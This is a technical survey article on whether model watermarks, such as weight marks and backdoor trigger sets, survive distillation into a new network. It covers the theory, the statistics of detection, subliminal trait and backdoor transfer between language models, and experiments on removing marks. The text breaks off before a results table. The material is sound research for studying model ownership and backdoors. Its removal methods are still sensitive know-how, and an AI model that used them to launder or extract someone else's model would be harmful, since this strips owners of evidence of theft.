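# Distilling a watermarked model into a new one: does the watermark survive?

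## Model watermarks, distillation, and the difference between laundering and extraction

A model watermark is a secret feature that a neural network's owner plants in it to recognise copies later. The idea comes from digital media, where publishers hide identifying signals in images, audio and video. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) applied it to trained networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. Training a large image classifier could then take weeks, but anyone could copy the resulting file, and they expected marketplaces for such files to appear. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, considered a seller whose customer shares or resells a network in breach of the licence. A watermark gives the owner evidence afterwards but does not prevent the breach.

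The mark has to survive whatever the new holder does to the network. Both papers tested fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and Uchida and colleagues also tested pruning, which sets small weights to zero. Adi and colleagues conceded at the outset that no scheme can stop someone from training an accurate, unmarked model from scratch on correct labels. Distillation falls between altering the marked network and training independently of it. The new network may start from scratch, but it learns from the marked network's answers and might pick up some trace of the mark from them.

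### Weight marks

A weight mark sits in the parameters (the weights), the numbers that training adjusts. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues writes a string of bits into one layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of many filters, small arrays of weights that the network slides across the picture. The order of the filters is arbitrary, so the owner first averages over them, which leaves a list *w* of *M* numbers. The secret key is a matrix *X* of random numbers with one row for each bit and one column for each averaged weight. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies row *j* by *w* and looks at the sign:

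bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Any network with a layer of the right shape yields bits under this rule, but in an unmarked one they are noise, and about half of them agree with any given message. To write a message of their own choosing, owners add a penalty to the training objective:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss on the task. E_R is small when every product Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ lies well on the correct side of zero, and λ sets how much this counts. Large networks have far more weights than their task requires, so training can usually satisfy both terms. Uchida and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and put 256 bits into a layer with 576 averaged weights. The test error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the mark. They could still read every bit after fine-tuning, and after pruning 65% of the layer's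 weights.

They also describe embedding a mark while "distilling". In that experiment, the network kept its trained weights and continued training on its own predictions, with the penalty added to embed the mark. The experiment did not test whether a mark passes to a new network.

### Trigger sets

The other classic kind of mark is in the network's behaviour. The owner chooses an answer for each of a set of odd inputs and trains the network on them along with the ordinary data. Security researchers call this a backdoor and usually treat it as a threat. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class, so one swirl of colour was labelled "automobile". They added two of these images to every training batch. The marked networks classified all 100 images as assigned. Unmarked networks did so for 7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred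 classes, which is about what guessing would give. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed.

An owner can check a trigger set by querying the suspect model and reading its answers, even when the model runs on somebody else's server. To check a weight watermark, the owner needs the suspect model's weights and a layer that fits the key.

### Distillation

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced distillation under that name as a way to compress large models into small ones. They proposed treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs rather than a particular set of parameter values. If that is right, copying the mapping transfers the knowledge to another network. The network that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one that learns them is called the student.

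A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. For three classes with scores 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero. At T = 5 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the higher temperature makes it much easier to see that the teacher ranks the second class above the third. Soft labels include this extra information because they give the teacher's full set of probabilities, while hard labels give only its top answer.

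The student trains to match the softened probabilities, and, where somebody knows the correct answers, to get those right as well:

L = αT² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q′)

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature *T*, *q′* is the student's at temperature 1, and *y* is the correct label. H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given *p* is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The gradients of the first term shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps changes in temperature from changing the balance between the terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly low weight on the second term, and a thief without correct labels can drop that term. When the teacher returns only its top answer, the first term becomes the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that answer. Training a language model on another model's writing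 works the same way, with each word or word fragment as a hard label.

The student receives only a set of inputs and the teacher's answers to them. The loss does not include the teacher's weights, so no term in it trains a student that starts from none of those weights to reproduce a watermark embedded in them. The trigger images are also absent from the loss, unless they happen to be among the inputs.

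A student can learn about kinds of input that were missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits on which they trained a student. It still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly after they raised its bias for that class. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. An abstract picture with an arbitrary label presumably has less in common with ordinary inputs than a 3 has with a 2 or an 8, but theory and experiment are needed to determine how much less.

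### Laundering and extraction

Distillation serves two rather different thieves. One already has the model file. Such a person could simply run the copy, but the copy contains the owner's marks, and distilling it into a fresh student is a way to get rid of them. This is laundering. The other can only send queries, usually through an API (the interface by which a company sells access to a model it keeps on its own servers), and distils in order to have a copy at all. This is extraction, and any loss of the watermark is a by-product. What the distiller holds decides what the student can learn from:

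| The distiller holds | The student can train on | Term |
|---|---|---|
| the weights | the teacher's probabilities, at any temperature | laundering |
| an API that returns probabilities | soft labels, as the API reports them | extraction |
| an API that returns one class | hard labels | extraction |
| an API or chatbot that returns text | written answers | extraction |

The person with the weights can do everything the others can, and can also alter or inspect the teacher directly.

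The literature does not separate the terms this way. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey and test of eleven watermarking schemes, classifies every attack that trains a new model on the marked model's answers as "model extraction", while noting that distillation with a temperature requires the weights. It also lists an attack named "neural laundering", which involves no student model and instead searches for the trigger pattern and prunes the weights that respond to it. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "extraction" more narrowly, for attacks in which the attacker chooses queries, collects the labels and trains a model on them, typically without knowing the victim's architecture or training data.

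### How an owner tests a suspect

When an owner runs the trigger set on a suspicious model, the watermark success rate is the share of triggers that get the prescribed answer. This rate is hard to interpret on its own, because an unrelated model would also match about one answer in ten by chance with ten classes, and about one in two for the bits of a weight mark. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (Yang, Dang and Chang, 2019) corrects for chance before comparing schemes. If *A* is the raw rate and *c* the number of possible answers, the corrected rate is (A − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c), or zero if that is negative. With ten classes, a raw 10% becomes 0, and 100% stays 100%.

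The owner then needs a decision threshold, a rate above which the mark counts as present. Liu and colleagues describe a trial with an accuser, a suspect and a judge, who can set the threshold in three ways. The judge can train several independent models and take their highest success rate, which catches most stolen models but sometimes flags an innocent one. The judge can instead extract several copies from a marked model and take their lowest rate, which protects innocent models but misses stolen ones with a slightly weaker mark. The third option is to average over both groups. In experiments on watermark removal, "removed" often means only that the rate fell below the chosen threshold.

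When the trigger labels are random, the false-positive rate can also be calculated exactly. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) show how in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. They do so for a family of lightweight classifiers, but the calculation doesn't depend on the type of model. If the owner drew each label at random from *C* classes, a model made without knowledge of the key matches each one with probability 1/C, even if the model strongly favours some classes. With ten classes, for example, a model that always answers "frog" will match about a tenth of the labels, because about a tenth of them are "frog". The number of matches therefore follows a binomial distribution. With 50 triggers and ten classes, a threshold of 14 matches keeps the false-positive rate below one in a thousand, at 0.029%. Poursiami and colleagues checked this with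 36,000 trials per dataset, using keys that nobody had embedded in the models, and found rates of 0.014% and 0.042% on their two ten-class image sets.

Now take 100 triggers, ten classes, and a suspect that gives 25 of the prescribed answers. The raw success rate is 25% and the corrected one about 17%, which looks like a mark that has mostly gone. But an unrelated model would score 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the probability that it reaches 25 or more is

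P(M ≥ 25) = Σₖ₌₂₅¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000013

or about one in 76,000. Twenty-one matches would already have been enough at the one-in-a-thousand level. So a student can lose three quarters of the trigger answers and still be recognisable.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the size of the trigger set. Five matches out of 20 are the same 25%, but luck produces them about 4% of the time. A single trigger provides almost no evidence, so owners who want a false-positive rate below one in ten thousand have to pool many queries, as *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) points out. Having more classes also helps. In an example from *DAWN* (2019), a scheme that falsifies a few of an API's answers, a model with 256 classes can miss 80% of its 70 triggers, and the probability of matching that many by luck is still below 2⁻⁶⁴. An owner who screens thousands of models needs some of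 this margin, because a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would flag a few unrelated models.

All this assumes that the accuser is honest and that the triggers behave independently of one another. A dishonest owner could query the suspect model first and then declare its answers to be the watermark. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which works like a sealed and dated envelope. That does not stop every fraud. Liu and colleagues prepared images with tiny alterations that push many independently trained models towards the same wrong answer, and committed to those in advance. Their false claims succeeded against all five schemes they tested, and against the model behind a commercial Amazon image-recognition service. The labels in such a set are no longer random with respect to the images, so the binomial figure is meaningless.

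The independence assumption can fail without any fraud. Many schemes give all their triggers the same target class, for instance by stamping a pattern on pictures of cats and labelling every one "dog". If an unrelated model classifies one stamped picture as a dog, it will probably classify others as dogs too, so the matches cluster. Even a correlation of 0.1 between triggers raises the standard deviation in the example above from 3 to almost 10, and 25 matches would then not be unusual. *DeepTracer* (2025) prescribes one label for all its triggers, yet calculates the risk of a false claim as if each of 2,000 samples had an independent 1/K chance of matching, where K is the number of classes. The resulting estimate is probably far too low.

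It is safer to measure how clean models behave. Lukas and colleagues generated 100 keys per scheme, ran them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models, and set each scheme's threshold at an estimated false-positive rate of 5%. The threshold for Adi and colleagues' random-label scheme was 15%, almost exactly what the binomial calculation would give. For two schemes with a single target class, the threshold was 7% when the trigger was a white square and 49% when it was random noise, in the worst setting they tried. Twenty-five matches out of 100 would therefore be strong evidence under the random-label scheme but no evidence under the random-noise scheme in that setting.

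## Theory: when a student inherits a mark

Suppose two students match the teacher on every input the distiller queried, but only one also gives the secret answers to the trigger set. Both have the same loss, so nothing in the objective favours the marked one. Behaviour on inputs the distiller never queried therefore need not transfer, which is the main theoretical argument for expecting distillation to remove a watermark.

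The mark may still transfer to a student that never sees the trigger inputs, just as a student model trained by Hinton and colleagues learned to recognize the digit 3 without ever seeing one. The mark disappears only if the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs reveal little about its trigger answers and the student's starting weights do not already contain the mark.

### General patterns and random triggers

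Networks seem to learn random labels differently from real ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real images with training on noise images or randomly assigned labels. They trained a network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starts. With real data, the network classified many of the same images correctly nearly every time, presumably because they fit patterns that many images share. With noise images, accuracy varied from one image to another no more than expected by chance. Adding more examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

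Yang and colleagues observed the same order within a single marked network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and, as triggers, 1,000 random images with random labels. The network fitted the random images only after it had learned the main features of the real ones. They inferred that the triggers occupy weights and connections largely independent of those for the main task. Distillation preserves accuracy on the main task, so it can lose what the network learned about the triggers.

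The timing supports only part of this. If the trigger answers followed from the general pattern, the network would get them right as soon as it learned the pattern, and it doesn't. But a network can use the same weights for things it learns at different times, so the training curves don't prove that the trigger answers are stored in a separate part of the network. The argument about unqueried inputs needs only the weaker claim that learning the general pattern does not also teach the triggers.

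### A linear example

A model with two weights is enough to show what can happen. The teacher's weights are (2, 3), so it gives the input (x₁, x₂) a score of 2x₁ + 3x₂. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into the probability of a "yes". Ordinary inputs always have x₂ = 0. The trigger is (0, 1), which scores 3, so the teacher answers "yes" to it with a probability of 95%. The second weight is the mark, and it has no effect on ordinary inputs.

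The student has weights *w* and learns from the teacher's soft labels. For one input *x*, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(σ(w·x) − σ(w\*·x)) x

where w\* stands for the teacher's weights. The gradient is always a multiple of the input. Ordinary inputs have a zero in second place, so training on them never changes the student's second weight. A student that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 0). It matches the teacher on every ordinary input, but its score for the trigger is 0, which is a coin flip.

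If the distiller queries (1, 0) and (1, 1), which together span the plane, the teacher returns scores of 2 and 5. Only the weights (2, 3) produce both scores, so the student recovers the mark even though the distiller never queried the trigger.

A student that starts from the marked weights (2, 3) already matches the teacher, so the gradient is zero and the mark stays. If a thief first damages the model so that it starts at (0, 3), training on ordinary inputs restores the first weight and leaves the mark in place.

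| Student's start | Queries | Student's final weights | Probability of "yes" on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | first axis only | (2, 0) | 50% |
| (0.4, −0.2) | first axis only | (2, −0.2) | 45% |
| (0, 0) | both axes | (2, 3) | 95% |
| (2, 3) | first axis only | (2, 3) | 95% |

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the general version for a linear student that starts at zero. It learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the queried inputs, meaning the part that lies in directions the queries cover. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to any starting point w₀:

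w_final = w₀ + P(w\* − w₀)

*P* is the projection onto the span of the queries. The student ends with the teacher's weights in the directions that the queries cover and keeps its own initial weights in all others.

The same theorem implies that a mark in a linear model is hard to remove by distillation. Phuong and Lampert also showed that if the inputs come from a continuous distribution over *d* dimensions, *d* of them almost surely span the whole space, and the student then recovers the teacher exactly. Ordinary inputs that lie exactly on one axis are a special case. With a little noise in x₂, the student would eventually recover the 3.

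This recovery can take a long time, though. If x₂ varies independently by about 0.01 while x₁ varies by about 1, the second weight approaches its target roughly 10,000 times more slowly than the first, because the speed depends on the square of the input's size. A distiller who stops when the student is accurate enough will stop long before the second weight reaches its target. The recovery also depends on soft labels, because the student can work out the exact score from them, while a hard label gives only the score's sign.

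### When soft labels determine the unqueried answers

Something similar can happen in nonlinear networks, even with random labels. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teachers memorise random points with random labels, leaving no pattern to learn. They then trained students on the teacher's answers for some of the points and tested them on the rest. In a small example with three classes, where students saw 60% of the points, those trained on plain class labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, no better than guessing, while those trained on soft labels got about 50%.

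In another experiment, the teacher was a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic without learning the rule. Students trained on its soft labels at temperature 10 got all the withheld sums right once they had seen a large enough share of the others. They did no better than the teacher on sums it had never memorised. At temperature 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as hard ones, the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová explain the perfect scores by arguing that, with enough soft labels, only the teacher's function satisfies all the constraints. In the linear example, queries at (1, 0) and (1, 1) also rule out every function but the teacher's.

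So a memorised answer may leak even if nobody asks for it. But the queried points in these experiments were of the same kind as the withheld ones, as if the distiller had some of the triggers and recovered the rest. A distiller who queries photographs of cats and lorries gets much less information about triggers that are abstract images. The results are more worrying for distillers whose queries range widely, such as those who train a generator to search for inputs on which teacher and student disagree, because the triggers are such inputs.

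### A shared starting point

A student can also inherit a behaviour through queries that appear unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues posted this finding in 2025 as *Subliminal Learning* and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, a language model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

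Their explanation is a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights θ₀, and therefore have the same architecture. The teacher moves a small distance Δ from there, for example by taking one gradient step on some task. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's answers, on any inputs whatever. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the proof. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each answer to the queried inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's move then changes those answers by about JΔ, and the student's first step is proportional to

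JᵀJΔ

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply this by Δ:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The product cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's move changed any of its answers on the queried inputs to first order. The student therefore never steps away from the teacher, and usually steps partly towards it. If the teacher's move was a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss, or at least does not increase it. This holds even if the queried inputs are unrelated to the task.

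This falls well short of guaranteeing that a watermark survives. In the linear example, a teacher and student that both start at (0, 0) satisfy all the assumptions if the steps are small. If Δ points along (2, 3) and the queries lie along the first axis, the student's step points along (2, 0). Its inner product with Δ is positive, as the theorem requires, but the second weight does not change. Similarly, when an owner trains the task and the mark together, the student may move toward the teacher by learning only the task.

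The theorem also covers only the first step, while real distillation takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies the later steps using an experiment from Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learns to classify digits. A student with the same initial weights then learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, using only images of random noise. Over 100 runs, these students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, with a range of 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

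Kitkana and Arora found that the student's update pointed slightly in the direction of better digit classification at 78% of the steps. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of only 0.0075, but this weak alignment was enough for the student to learn to classify digits because it persisted. When they removed this small component at every step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

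Another experiment by Zhang and Chen is closer to watermarking. They trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped to make the teacher. The student started from the same clean network, but trained only on the teacher's digit scores for digit images. In a simple network with four hidden units, the student made the swap at 41% of the teacher's rate. This share declined in wider networks of the same type and was practically zero in two small convolutional networks (the usual type for images).

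Zhang and Chen explain this with the same kind of projection as in the linear formula. They calculated that, to a first approximation, about 11% of the weight change that caused the swap was visible in the digit scores for the narrow network, and almost none for the convolutional ones. These networks are tiny, and each convolutional one had only three runs. Still, the students lost the hidden labels, which one would not expect just from knowing that they shared the teacher's starting point.

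Language models can pass on a trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teachers then generated number sequences, and students built on the same base model learned to match the teachers' probabilities for the next number. Although this training data contained no names and no French, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The rate for individual students ranged from 15% to 39%. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name.

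As a watermark success rate, 23.5% would be easy to detect, because an unmarked model would hardly ever switch to French at a woman's name. But transfer was much harder without the probabilities. A student trained on the written numbers alone needed a dataset 50 times larger, with 4.5 million sequences. Its success rate reached 17% during training but was 8.5% at the end.

### Students with a different start or architecture

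The theorem does not cover a fresh student, which starts with none of the teacher's trained weights, so it does not predict whether such a student will inherit the mark. A fresh student has its own matrix *J*, and the product of its first step with the teacher's move can have either sign. If the architecture also differs, the two lists of weights have different lengths, and the angle between them is undefined.

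The early experiments found no inheritance between different base models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' work did not pass from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to a Qwen model from Alibaba. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters from 27% to as much as 60%. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron model reached only 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although direct training brought Nemotron to 81%, which shows it could learn the task.

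Two papers offer explanations for why the start matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates data. On this account, a bias shifts the numbers in an arbitrary way, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from that shift. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction in the network's internal activity that produces the trait. That direction presumably does little to produce the trait in a network that organises its activity differently.

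The newest evidence contradicts the claim that a shared start is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked with small language models whose initial weights, training data, size and architecture they could vary. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on them. In each run, Tang and colleagues compared the student's probability of naming the animal with that of students whose teachers had no such preference. These are some of their results for training on the written numbers, where Pythia and OLMo are two families of models:

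| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these are above chance, so preferences transfer between architectures. The effect is usually small, though, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it worsened the student's general language ability.

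With soft labels, however, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in one set of comparisons students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's soft labels include a probability for the word "bear" at every position, even if the word never occurs in the text. When Tang and colleagues took animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. In those cases the student had been learning the preference fairly directly from the probabilities of animal names.

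Much of this may not apply to watermarks. Two language models trained on human text already associate bears with many other things, and a slight push may be enough to make either of them prefer bears. Another model has no such existing associations between the inputs in a trigger set and their random labels. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, and the French backdoor passed only between models with the same base. The best prediction is still that a student with a new architecture will lose a random trigger set unless the queries reach it, though it might keep a faint trace of a broad tendency in the teacher.

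A thief can start a student from the same weights as the teacher without realising it. Many owners build on a public base model and add their mark during fine-tuning. A thief who queries the marked model through an API and distils it into the same public base gives the student that same start, even without ever having the marked weights. The theorem applies to that student, at least for its first training step.

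### A certificate for small changes to the weights

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, offer a mathematical guarantee that a trigger set survives. It is a guarantee about the weights, unlike the bit-recovery certificates of TwinMark, which concern marks in a model's outputs. The owner adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights, measures the accuracy on the trigger set, and repeats this many times. The median of these results is the smoothed accuracy. If a thief changes the weights by a total distance of less than ε (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the smoothed accuracy cannot fall below a certain percentile of the original results:

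smoothed accuracy after the change ≥ the 100·Φ(−ε/σ)th percentile before it

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the owner looks up the 16th percentile of the noisy results. This works because moving the weights only shifts the noise distribution, and after a small shift it still mostly overlaps the original. To make the guarantee useful, Bansal and colleagues also add noise to the weights while they train the network on the triggers. For one type of trigger on CIFAR-10, they certified an accuracy of 100% up to a distance of 0.6, 51% at a distance of 1, and 5% at 1.2.

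The certificate does not cover a student trained from a fresh initialization. Such a student's weights will normally be far outside the certified radius, and if its architecture differs from the teacher's, the distance is undefined. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of whether two networks behave alike, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections can move the weights a long way without changing any output.

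Bansal and colleagues nevertheless report high survival after "distillation". On CIFAR-10, after 50 epochs (passes over the data), the student still gave the prescribed answer to 81% of the triggers with hard labels and to all of them with soft labels. The student began as a copy of the marked network and continued training on that network's own answers, so, like the linear student that starts at (2, 3), it had almost nothing to correct.

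The certificate cannot explain these figures. In the first epoch, at the same learning rate, the weights moved a distance of about 19, far beyond the certified radius. An ordinary trigger set without the added noise also kept 81% after training with soft labels. When the copy trained on the correct labels instead of the teacher's answers, its weights moved about as far, but only 11% of the prescribed answers remained. Survival seems to be high because the copy both starts from the marked weights and trains on the marked network's answers.

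Even with that start, hard-label distillation with a much higher learning rate and a penalty on the weights reduced the mark on CIFAR-10 to 27% and the smoothed accuracy to zero. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not withstand "ground-up distillation", in which the student starts from random weights.

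## Experiments with real data: weight marks and trigger sets after distillation

The most direct test is to mark a classifier, distil it on images similar to its training data, and check the student for the mark. Yang and colleagues did this with five kinds of mark. They trained each teacher on 80% of the training images from either MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and used the other 20% for distillation. The students started from scratch and were smaller than the teachers. For MNIST, the teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, and the student's hidden layers had 800 each. Each student trained for 500 epochs on a mixture of correct labels and the teacher's soft labels, at a temperature of 5, 10 or 15.

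### Five marks in a smaller student

Four of the five marks were weight marks. One replaces the last binary digits of the weights with the owner's message. Another trains the weights to have prescribed signs, and a third makes the weights correlate with a secret list of numbers. The fourth is Uchida and colleagues' scheme. The fifth mark was a set of 1,000 trigger images with random labels. In each image, a point starts at the centre of a blank picture and wanders from pixel to pixel, giving each one a random value.

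All four weight marks scored zero after distillation, but Yang and colleagues didn't try to read them. They counted the marks as destroyed because the student doesn't contain the parameters that held the message and its layers have different sizes.

After correction for chance, the marked teachers had a success rate of 100% on the trigger set. Their students scored between 3.2% and 3.7% on MNIST and between 0% and 3.2% on CIFAR-10, depending on the temperature. The students matched the teacher's 98% accuracy on MNIST and reached 80% to 82% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83% for the teacher. Students of unmarked teachers were equally accurate to within 0.1 percentage points, so removing the mark did not reduce accuracy further.

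A set of 1,000 triggers can reveal a faint trace of the watermark, so even 3.7% needs checking. It corresponds to 133 matches, where chance would give 100. If the labels are random, an unrelated model would get at least that many only about once in 2,000 attempts. But the student of an unmarked teacher got 118 matches on the same triggers, which suggests that digit classifiers tend to match these particular labels slightly more often than chance. The remaining difference of 15 matches is about what noise would produce.

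The same trigger set survived fine-tuning and pruning. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the marked networks on the held-out fifth of the data, every trigger answer remained, and pruning 40% of the weights didn't remove any either. Yet distilling on the same held-out images produced a student without the mark. This fits the argument about unqueried inputs, since only the fine-tuned network started with the trigger answers.

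### Mixing the mark into ordinary answers

If a mark disappears because ordinary answers reveal too little about it, an owner can try to make them reveal more. Yang and colleagues proposed a method for this called ingrain. The owner first trains a separate network, the ingrainer, on nothing but the trigger images and their labels. It has the same architecture as the classifier. The owner then freezes the ingrainer and trains the classifier with an extra term in the loss:

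L(F) = (1/|D|) Σ [ ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · ℓ(F_T(x), G(x)) ]

The sum runs over the ordinary training images *x* with correct labels *y*. *F* is the classifier, F_T is the classifier with its outputs softened at temperature *T*, *G* is the ingrainer and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The second term pulls the classifier's outputs on these images towards the ingrainer's, in effect distilling the ingrainer into the classifier. The ingrainer was never trained on real digits, so its outputs on them are nonsense, but they depend on the weights that memorised the triggers. The owner also adds the triggers to the training data, as in an ordinary trigger-set scheme. With λ = 0, only that scheme remains.

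These are the results for students distilled at temperature 10, with success rates corrected for chance:

| λ | MNIST: trigger success | MNIST: student accuracy | CIFAR-10: trigger success | CIFAR-10: student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 98.3% | 0% | 80.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 96.9% | 3.3% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 96.4% | 5.3% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 96.0% | 10.1% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 95.7% | 11.6% | 75.2% |
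| 8 | 32.7% | 95.6% | 14.7% | 74.1% |

The students never saw the triggers and had a different number of units from the teacher, yet on MNIST they gave 22% to 33% of the secret trigger answers. Random trigger answers can therefore pass to a fresh student if the owner has made ordinary answers depend on them.

The CIFAR-10 results would be stronger evidence than they look. A corrected rate of 5.3% means 148 matches out of 1,000, which an unrelated model would reach about once in a million attempts.

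The larger problem is that ingraining lowers the teacher's accuracy. With λ = 1, the marked CIFAR-10 teacher was 81% accurate, compared with 83% for a teacher with an ordinary trigger set. With λ = 8, accuracy fell to 71%, a loss few owners would accept to protect a model. Strong ingraining also made the mark easier to remove by fine-tuning, after which 83% of the mark remained at λ = 8 on CIFAR-10.

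Yang and colleagues tested ingrain only against students that learned from soft labels. The method works through small shifts in the teacher's probabilities. A distiller who receives only the top answer would not see most of these shifts, so training on hard labels would probably weaken the mark considerably.

### Hard labels and the cost of a student

A student can learn the marked model's task from hard labels alone. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained students from random weights on unlabelled pictures, using only the class that the marked model returned for each. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they gave half of the training data to the owner and the other half to the distiller. On CIFAR-100, this split would have lowered accuracy by 10%, so they let the two datasets overlap.

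They tested three kinds of trigger. Two of them add a fixed logo or a fixed noise pattern to ordinary pictures and give all the results one label. The third is the set of abstract images from Adi and colleagues. The success rates below are raw, so chance is about 10% on the first two datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100:

| Dataset and trigger | Success rate in the student | Accuracy lost | Minutes to train the teacher | Minutes to train the student |
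|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logo | 9.6% | 0.3% | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, noise | 8.5% | 0.2% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, abstract images | 8.6% | 0.2% | 2.6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 8.1% | 3.7% | 166 | 244 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 3.4% | 2.4% | 178 | 208 |
| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 20% | 3% | 112 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, abstract images | 1% | 1.2% | 203 | 177 |

Six of the seven marks fell to about chance or below. The seventh kept a success rate of 20%, twice chance. With 100 random-label triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model would give 20 or more of the prescribed answers only about once in 500 attempts. Shafieinejad and colleagues count all seven marks as removed, although their definition of full removal requires a success rate close to chance.

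In most cases the student took longer to train than the teacher had, but the distiller does not have to collect correct labels, which can cost more than the computing. Shafieinejad and colleagues needed only 50,000 queries to copy a network with 460,000 parameters. The designers of the logo and noise triggers had relied on an earlier estimate of 100 queries per parameter, which would have come to 46 million for this network.

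They also distilled teachers at several stages of their training, and found that a mark survived better when the teacher was still inaccurate. In their MNIST example, the logo triggers made up 10% of the training data and all had the same label, so a half-trained teacher gave that label too often, and its student picked up the same bias. Such a student would score well on the trigger set just because it overuses one class, which is another reason to distrust success rates for triggers that share a label.

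### Trigger sets that survived

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test and got much more mixed results. They marked models with eleven schemes on each of five datasets, for 55 teachers in total. The students had the same architecture as their teachers and were trained from scratch. The distiller had half of the test set, plus pictures from an unrelated dataset labelled by the marked model, such as pictures of clothing for MNIST.

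The table gives raw success rates for some of the schemes on three of the datasets. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, so the success rate expected by chance is about 2% for random labels.

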